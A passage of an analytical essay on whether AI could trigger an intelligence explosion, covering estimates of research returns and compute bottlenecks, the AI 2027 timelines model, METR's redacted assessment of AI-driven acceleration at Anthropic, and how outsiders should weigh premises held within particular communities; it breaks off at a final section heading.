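In the mathematical half of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take their estimates of r from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which measured how progress in software responded to research effort. When Kirk-Giannini announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader compared its figures with the source. The paper put r at 1.51 for linear programming, a widely used method of optimisation, but the median in Erdil's table was 1.077. The paper also gave a 90 percent interval of 0.082 to 2.42, but the lower end should have been 0.82.

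Kirk-Giannini accepted the correction to the interval and explained that the paper was meant to use Erdil's simpler estimates, which depend less on the choice of statistical model. With those estimates, a figure of 1.58 should have been 1.66. The reader could catch these mistakes because the paper stated its premise as a number and cited a source. The corrected interval is the more serious problem for forecasting, because growth slows down at an r of 0.82 and explodes at an r of 2.42.

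The paper's default assumption is that twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much research. A critic in the comments objected that newly hired people bring their own ideas and training, while copies of an AI system are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining Ava, one of the best researchers at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A laboratory that hired more people instead would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a couple of extra Avas would work well, but thought that a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots.

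The model shows how much it matters whether copies repeat each other's work. Suppose research effort is proportional to Aᵐ, where m is 1 if the copies' work adds up fully and less if it partly overlaps. Growth then accelerates if am > b, or equivalently if m > 1/r. If r is 1.66, m only has to exceed 0.60, so an explosion is possible if doubling the number of copies raises research effort by more than about 52 percent. If r is 1.077, doubling the copies has to raise it by more than 90 percent. Shared blind spots would therefore have to be severe to prevent an explosion if r is 1.66, but could easily prevent one if r is 1.077.

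But critics should not count duplicated work twice. Human researchers also duplicate one another's work, and the exponent a already allows for that, so only the extra duplication among clones should lower m.

### Whether computing power stops the process

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often doubt that AI could build better chips fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in software alone, which wouldn't need better chips. But AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of computing power. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the computing power available for experiments stayed the same, most of them might have little to do.

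Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace computing power with researchers' work. It changes the condition for an explosion as follows:

- If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and a still only has to be greater than b.
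- If σ is exactly 1, a has to be multiplied by the share of research that depends on labour, and the result has to be greater than b.
- If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits research effort, so an explosion requires b to be negative. Ideas would have to get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

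The study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compared the ratio of computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which suggests that computing power and staff are good substitutes.

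But the best models also grew, and researchers may need to test their ideas on models of nearly the same size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore suggest that an explosion is either plausible or nearly impossible, depending on what counts as an input to research.

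I don't think the second estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power most laboratories used for research, so they assumed it was a third of what they used for training, for every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, because the method depends on changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed.

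### The position in 2026

In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, describe Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings as inconclusive. They examine whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their main calculation it requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1.

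The first number is the return to research, r. The model sets it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. There was almost no direct evidence for this number. The third is how many points the index gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, estimated at 6.5. With these values, the product is greater than 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5).

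For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

To see how close this is to reality, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Studies from around that time had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

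That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. They also expect the gain per point to be increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 could be too low for the newest models.

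METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note about the paper by two of its authors, describes the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

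An acceleration could also be confined to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then improve quickly at making algorithms efficient but slowly at messier tasks. That would be a real feedback loop, but concluding that it would lead to a break in human history would require a further argument.

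### The AI 2027 timelines model

These models are simple enough that a reader can find the most important assumption, which can be hard to see in a more detailed model. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One of the forecast's methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, which measures how long the tasks that AI systems can complete take a skilled person. The forecasters ran many simulations with uncertain inputs, and in a large share of them, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the last.

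This is Solomonoff's series again, but each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before, instead of 50 percent. Together, the doublings take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whatever it is today. The table shows that the starting point matters little.

| Growth needed to reach the target | If every doubling takes six months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
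| --- | --- | --- |
| About a thousandfold | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| About a millionfold | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| About a billionfold | 15 years | 4.8 years |

A forecaster who overestimated today's AI by a factor of a million would be wrong by ten years if every doubling took the same time, but by only a year and a half if each doubling took less time than the last.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this a central objection in a June 2025 critique. Entering an absurdly short time horizon for present AI systems barely changed the forecast in these simulations. The forecast date therefore depended mostly on the shape of the curve and little on measurements of present AI. The blogger thought the forecasters had given only thin arguments for that shape.

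Lifland corrected some mistakes but defended the use of a curve that reaches infinity. An AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. So if such a system is ever built, the horizon has to become infinite at some finite date. This is a good argument, and Ord agrees that an infinite time horizon wouldn't be absurd, since it would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests. But the argument doesn't support any particular curve. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the five years would become ten.

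Lifland, Kokotajlo and two colleagues later built a new version, the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding several years later than the original forecast had. This model was still complicated, and in February 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simpler one based on it. His model had only eight parameters and predicted that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. With so few parameters, a critic can change each one in turn and see which ones the date depends on.

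## What measurements of AI research can show

Forecasts such as Kwa's depend on how much AI already helps the people who build it. Researchers can look for two things that would have to come before a singularity: AI speeding up AI research, and that speed-up growing as the systems improve. If AI doubles the pace of progress only once, growth is still exponential, only faster. The singularity hypothesis requires compounding improvements, such as the pace doubling again and again.

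### Counting code, asking engineers and timing work

Code is the easiest output of AI research to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Engineers with a fast assistant also write code that wasn't worth writing before. If useful work rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code means 2.8 times the work, and if it rises with the cube root, twice the work. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

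Companies can also ask their staff how much AI increases their productivity. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that if this were literally true, Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI assistance but have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers a speed-up that large very unlikely. An engineer who finishes one coding task in a quarter of the time could honestly report a fourfold gain without meeting this definition.

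Researchers can time people's work instead of relying on their impressions of how fast they are. METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, so the result is weak evidence about 2026, but it shows why a laboratory shouldn't assume that a popular tool saves time.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, in which developers had to do some of their work without AI. Many refused to take part for that reason (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*), and such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. If AI doubled the speed of half the developers and did nothing for the rest, and everyone in the first half stayed away, the trial would find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay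 from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who joined, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

Benchmarks don't require finding volunteers, but they cover a narrow kind of work. SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on real software problems. In March 2026, METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests.

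### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and then how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

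The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

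The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the scale. In the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, 6.5 points anywhere on the public index correspond to a 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post that redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, would mean that exponential growth had become faster, but a compounding speed-up would require the line to keep bending upward.

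How progress looks also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose a company's score rises 15 points every year while its spending triples. A graph against time shows steady progress, but a graph against spending shows each point costing three times as much as it did the year before. Such diminishing returns do not rule out an intelligence explosion, which could still happen if better AI increases research effort fast enough to offset them.

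METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would be a reason to distrust the 1.9 figure. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already score close to the maximum, so the benchmarks are becoming less able to measure further progress.

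### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current increase in pace, perhaps 80 percent, so the speed-up from AI is smaller than the total. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table applies the same 80 percent to METR's other figures.

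| Estimate of the new pace | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 1.36 | 2.1 |

The 80 percent figure is much less secure than the 1.9 figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Other possible explanations remain, such as better management or a lucky run of ideas. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation.

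Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute, and the two growth rates add up. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
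2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of the work. Cotra takes two to three times as a cautious range for algorithms, which requires four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months of it, the researchers need an even larger boost, perhaps tenfold.

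Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated result. The agreement is less impressive because the calculation is sensitive to its starting point. If the speed-up from AI is 1.3, as in the first row of the table, and algorithms supplied half of past progress, the first two steps give only about 2.6 times as much work. The staff figure is also a self-report, and earlier self-reports are why people wanted a better measurement.

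Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually, thinks people are too quick to infer an intelligence explosion from the automation of tasks. He thinks software companies have already tested this inference. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while humans remain a bottleneck because they still do the work in between that is hard to formalize. Individual scientists have also become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He suspects that researchers who all use the same AI will have increasingly similar ideas.

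This is a good objection to counting code or automated tasks. It is weaker against METR's main estimate, which measures how fast the models improve and so already includes any delay humans cause. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best. He could accept the estimate of 1.9 and still deny that progress on harder-to-define work has sped up. METR also says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

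### Whether the speed-up compounds

The acceleration might also have been a single jump. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a jump at Claude Mythos, an especially capable Anthropic model, and growth at the old rate otherwise. METR also had scores for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz thinks these rule out a jump with no change in pace, but a jump combined with faster growth remains possible. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well, at least when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models are left out. Some of the points may be different versions of one underlying model, so the graph may contain fewer independent observations than it seems to.

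The next table shows why a single year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether progress is compounding. In each invented case, the index rose by 15 points a year and then by 29 in a single year.

| Pattern after the change | Gain after six months | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A steady 29 points a year | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
| A jump of 4 points, then 25 a year | 16.5 | 29 | 54 |
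| A pace that climbs steadily from 15 a year | 11 | 29 | 86 |

The three cases differ by at most 5.5 points at six months, which would be hard to detect with a handful of models, and they reach the same total at the end of the first year. By the end of the second year, the case with the rising pace is far ahead. Data from late 2026 and 2027 should therefore be much more informative than another analysis of the same year, if the benchmarks aren't saturated by then.

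Sustaining a doubled pace would take more than a one-off gain from a better tool. In the standard model, research effort has to double once for every r doublings of the software, so for the software to keep doubling twice as often, research effort must too. Cotra points out that Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply a growing boost. If the pace stays at its new level through 2027 without faster growth in computing power, AI's contribution will have kept growing, even though progress looks steady on a graph.

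We can also compare Cotra's tenfold boost with the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Spread over 29 points, a tenfold gain is about 8 percent per point. The threshold was about 15 percent per point if r is 1, and about 7 percent if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, so even a very large boost exceeds only the lower threshold. The comparison is rough because a point on Anthropic's index may differ from a point on the public one, and some of the boost came before October 2025. But it shows that a doubled pace doesn't by itself establish that the process can sustain its own acceleration.

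*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant evidence because shortages of data or computing power could plausibly cause the pace to fall back. But the finding covers only one year, and a bottleneck may become visible only once everything else has sped up.

This evidence bears most directly on the weak version of the singularity hypothesis, since a year at double speed is a mild example of the burst it predicts. It supports the strong version less. The person who gave the weak version a 30 percent chance, and thought that one burst in twenty would become a full explosion, gave the strong version 1.5 percent. If METR's findings made this person certain that a burst had begun, their probability for the strong version would rise to 5 percent. To go higher,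 they would need evidence that more than one burst in twenty becomes a full explosion.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

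Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument dealt with full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which METR believed was happening at Anthropic by October.

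METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had to rely on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release: its own tests, and the lack of public reports that anyone had automated a key field with the model. The lack of reports was informative because people outside Anthropic were using the model, and someone who had automated a whole field of research would probably have attracted attention. It would mean very little for a model that only the company's staff can use.

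A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have approved the February report. But a bad survey can support a false conclusion in a later year, and readers would have no way to tell. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

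Benzinga (2026) reported that, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. The company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2. One leading indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That is surely right, because a reader told only that the figure is below 2 might imagine 1.3, and none of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

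Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 as a threshold, which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, a company that has to act at 2 needs to have decided in advance what to do.

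### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

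The redactions let outsiders examine the index scores behind the 1.9, as dprkay did, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI or for seeing no bottleneck ahead. Those last two findings are the ones that bear on compounding, so outsiders have more reason to believe that the pace has risen than that it will keep rising.

Readers have METR's testimony for the hidden part. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is causing most of the acceleration, and that METR would report this 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The report then has a Bayes factor of 4 and raises the probability to about 63 percent. If METR would report it half the time even when it was false, the factor is 1.6 and the probability rises only to about 41 percent.

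There are reasons to trust METR's account. METR is funded by donations and has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding doesn't seem to reflect a prior belief. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

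Other facts count the other way. METR admits that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports have all been toward more concern, so they show that METR will contradict a reassuring company, but not that it would resist an alarming conclusion. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements.

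Agreement from other people adds little unless they have seen new evidence. Newspapers and bloggers repeated the 80 percent figure within days, but they all got it from METR. Anthropic has seen all the data, so its statement that it broadly agrees with the conclusions is worth more. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving quickly. The same finding also invites regulation and could trigger the company's own safety threshold, so it is unclear which conclusion its incentives favor.

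In November, Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified withholding the material from publication, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

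Byrne's distinction is a good one, because letting a few more qualified people read the evidence under a promise of secrecy reveals nothing to rivals and means the public no longer depends on a single group's judgement. Independent readers would be especially useful because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders would have reason to be more confident in METR's conclusion if these readers reached it independently, and if the readers disagreed with one another, outsiders would learn that the hidden evidence is less decisive than it appears from a single verdict.

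## Premises accepted only within some communities

The dispute over METR's assessment concerns evidence that outsiders can't see. In most of the older disputes, everyone can read the argument for a singularity, but only some people accept its premises. Suppose the members of a group all believe that AI will soon do any research a person can do, and that each improved system will find further improvements. An argument from those premises to an intelligence explosion may convince the whole group. But this argument gives no reason to accept its conclusion to a reader who rejects either premise, however rigorous its steps are.

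### A science and a sect

People can reasonably believe things that only specialists understand. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and few people have ever understood its mathematics. In 1954 a small group gathered around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. Both physicists and Martin's followers worked from premises that outsiders had no direct reason to accept.

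Agreement within a group is weak evidence for a belief if people who doubt it tend to leave. When a sect's unconvinced members leave, those who remain will nearly all agree, whether the doctrine is true or false, so the Bayes factor of their agreement is close to 1. Physics has a milder form of this problem, because students who think a theory is nonsense seldom specialize in it.

Outsiders have better reasons to trust general relativity, mainly its predictions. The theory implied that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's physics suggested. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and reported a result close to Einstein's figure. Newspaper readers who couldn't have checked the equations could understand that. Martin's group also made a clear prediction, but when no flood came, Martin reported a new message saying that the group's faith had saved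 the world, an explanation that would have fitted any day without a flood.

The two communities also treat critics differently. A physicist can build a career on finding an error in an accepted theory, while a sect member who finds an error in the sect's teachings is likely to lose their friends.

People who expect an intelligence explosion resemble the physicists in some ways. They publish their arguments, and many of them write on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The forum also carries a summary of Thorstad's case against their position. AI has begun to speed up AI research, as they expected. But their distinctive prediction, a long explosion, can't be tested yet, so for now they need to give outsiders other reasons to accept their premises.

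### Conditional and weaker claims

One way to handle a disputed premise is to put it in an "if" clause. Under *Summary*, the forum digest, a commenter said some people had considered asking economists how likely explosive growth would be if human-level machine intelligence and capable robots existed. The commenter specified a machine that could match a person using about a tenth of an H100 (a powerful AI chip) and could run five times as fast as a person. A robot body would cost $20,000. An economist can answer this question without believing that anyone will build such machines.

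A conditional argument has a weakness because an outsider can accept all of it and still ignore it. Suppose two people both give explosive growth a 90 percent chance if the machines exist, but one gives the machines a 70 percent chance and the other gives them 2 percent. The argument then supports a 63 percent probability of explosive growth for the first person and 1.8 percent for the second. They can at least see that they disagree about whether the machines will exist, not about the economics.

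Another way is to weaken the premise. A commenter in the same discussion proposed defining "singularity" as a large acceleration in growth, such as the economy growing more than tenfold within a decade, which takes about 26 percent a year. The commenter chose this figure because it is modest for a singularity prediction but extreme by ordinary standards.

A weaker premise supports a smaller conclusion, though. Thorstad had insisted in the discussion on separating *accelerated* growth, a jump to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, in which the rate keeps rising. Steady growth of 26 percent a year would only be accelerated. Another participant pointed out that AI able to do most people's jobs might still be unable to overpower them. The person who proposed the tenfold definition accepted that humans might remain easily in control, and suggested separate names for mass automation and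 for existential risk from AI. This is the right way to weaken a claim, because nobody can then use support for either of the two claims to argue for the other.

### Academic terms

Insiders can also rewrite their case to meet the rules of an academic field. When Kirk-Giannini announced *Rebooting the Singularity* on the forum, he said that he and Davidson were writing for a journal and so could not rely on priors they had made up without published evidence. Thorstad has made a related complaint about effective altruists who quickly attach probabilities to models of existential risk. He wrote in a forum comment that "assignments of probability are not arguments" and need an argument themselves.

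The rule helps outsiders because they can check published numbers, as a reader did with Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's. But readers still need a prior, or starting probability. Nobody has published the frequency of intelligence explosions, so readers have to supply their own prior, and insiders will choose a much higher one than outsiders. An author could instead state a prior as a personal judgement and show what follows from several others.

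Academic presentation can also hide where a premise came from. Fisher and Severini recount that in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31 percent. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents got their expectations from the singularity writing that Bostrom had rejected.

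The surveys don't show what the respondents had read, so this suspicion is plausible but unconfirmed. The sample is a serious problem either way, because people who think the whole subject is silly rarely go to conferences about it or fill in surveys on it.

### Evidence that science leaves out

A bolder defence is that rational people needn't wait for scientific agreement. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, imagines that your friend, a police commissioner, tells you in confidence who runs organised crime in your city. You would be foolish to insult the man, so the commissioner's word must be strong evidence. A court still shouldn't convict on it, because commissioners who could jail people on their word alone would soon abuse the power.

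Yudkowsky thinks science admits only some of the evidence that should affect a rational person's beliefs. He defines scientific knowledge as generalizations that anyone can test by experiment. He says readers should believe that he was wearing white socks when he wrote his essay, and that Alexander the Great existed, even though they can't test either claim by experiment.

Hanson asked in the comments whether a paper about one particular supernova would not count as science under this definition. Yudkowsky replied that the data are scientific evidence because astronomers use them to form generalizations, but that the observation of that supernova through a certain telescope is a historical fact. He was willing to treat the boundary of science as a social choice, as long as everything inside it is also Bayesian evidence.

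A singularity would happen at most once, and no one could confirm it before it happened. This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to consider a singularity until science has confirmed one.

However, the defence works badly between communities. One reader of the essay noticed that they would need scientific evidence to be persuaded by someone they distrusted, but much less from someone they trusted. As with METR's account of its redacted evidence, the strength of the testimony depends on how often the witness would give it if it were false. Someone who thinks the commissioner is corrupt would expect false accusations to be common. Another reader added that the accusation becomes less believable if the commissioner stands to gain power from it. Forecasts are likewise less believable when the research group making them uses them to raise money.

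In a later essay, *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky complained that scientific standards only require people to give in once the evidence is unmistakable, even if that takes a generation. Probability theory requires an exact answer at every stage. If 1 percent of the women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and, say, 10 percent of those who don't, then a woman with a positive result has a 7.5 percent chance of having cancer. Both "she has it" and "there's no proof, so she doesn't" are wrong. Nobody has comparable figures for an intelligence explosion, so by Yudkowsky's own standard, people may form an opinion now, but very few could justify a confident one.

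### Publish or defer

The sharpest argument in the comments on *Summary*, published in May 2024, was over which side had the burden of proof. One commenter wrote that the best models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn output into more AI workers. The models predict this even with strongly diminishing returns to research. Under weaker assumptions, the commenter added, growth could still reach ten times the rate of today's leading economies.

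Thorstad replied that his paper was about a technological singularity, and that professional economists could discuss an economic one without his help. He said they generally consider the idea of an economic singularity fringe, though many take it seriously enough to discuss. If the commenter's institute wanted to contribute, he said, it should publish in a leading economics journal and present its work at reputable departments, which would probably mean hiring people with economics doctorates. Otherwise it should "defer to the literature", which he described as quite sceptical.

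The commenter who had described the question about $20,000 robots doubted that this was worth doing. People had considered arguing the matter with economists but, as far as the commenter knew, had never tried. The commenter had advised against it. They suspected that the economists' real objection was "this is crazy, so I reject the premise", that economists would have little to contribute, and that persuading arbitrary economists would bring little credibility or influence. They thought talking to some economists would be a better start than writing a paper.

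Thorstad is right about the model. The claim that standard economics predicts an explosion is a claim about economics, so economists are most likely to find a mistake in it. The first commenter made a small mistake by crediting the model to Paul Romer's Nobel Prize-winning work, because the version in which ideas get harder to find comes from Charles Jones.

But "publish or defer" also gives economists authority over the premise that machines will be able to do most people's work, which is mainly a claim about machines rather than economics. An economist who rejects that premise hasn't shown that the growth model is wrong. The sceptical literature is also weaker support than Thorstad suggests. Fisher and Severini report that Daron Acemoglu, a leading sceptic among economists, deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and distrusted longer forecasts, so his results are weak evidence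 about an explosion in the 2040s. Other economists they cite did look further ahead, and some concluded that AI could transform productivity, especially if it reaches human level.

Thorstad can't really exclude economics from his subject either. His evidence that ideas get harder to find comes largely from a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, and he takes his point about bottlenecks from economists who study AI and growth. If their findings are relevant to a technological singularity, so are models that build on them.

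The second commenter is right that "this is crazy" is little evidence for or against the conditional claim. But the commenter was guessing at the economists' reasons and acknowledged that nobody had asked them. Economists might know, for instance, how long it takes to build factories for the robots, which would be useful to hear even from someone who thinks the robots will never exist. The question about chips and robot bodies would be a good first question because it contains no premise for the economist to reject.

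Outsiders should also explain what evidence would persuade them. Another reader asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of people stumbling into an intelligence explosion. That's a fair question, because insiders can try to meet a standard only if they know what it is, and "many excellent reasons" is vague.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

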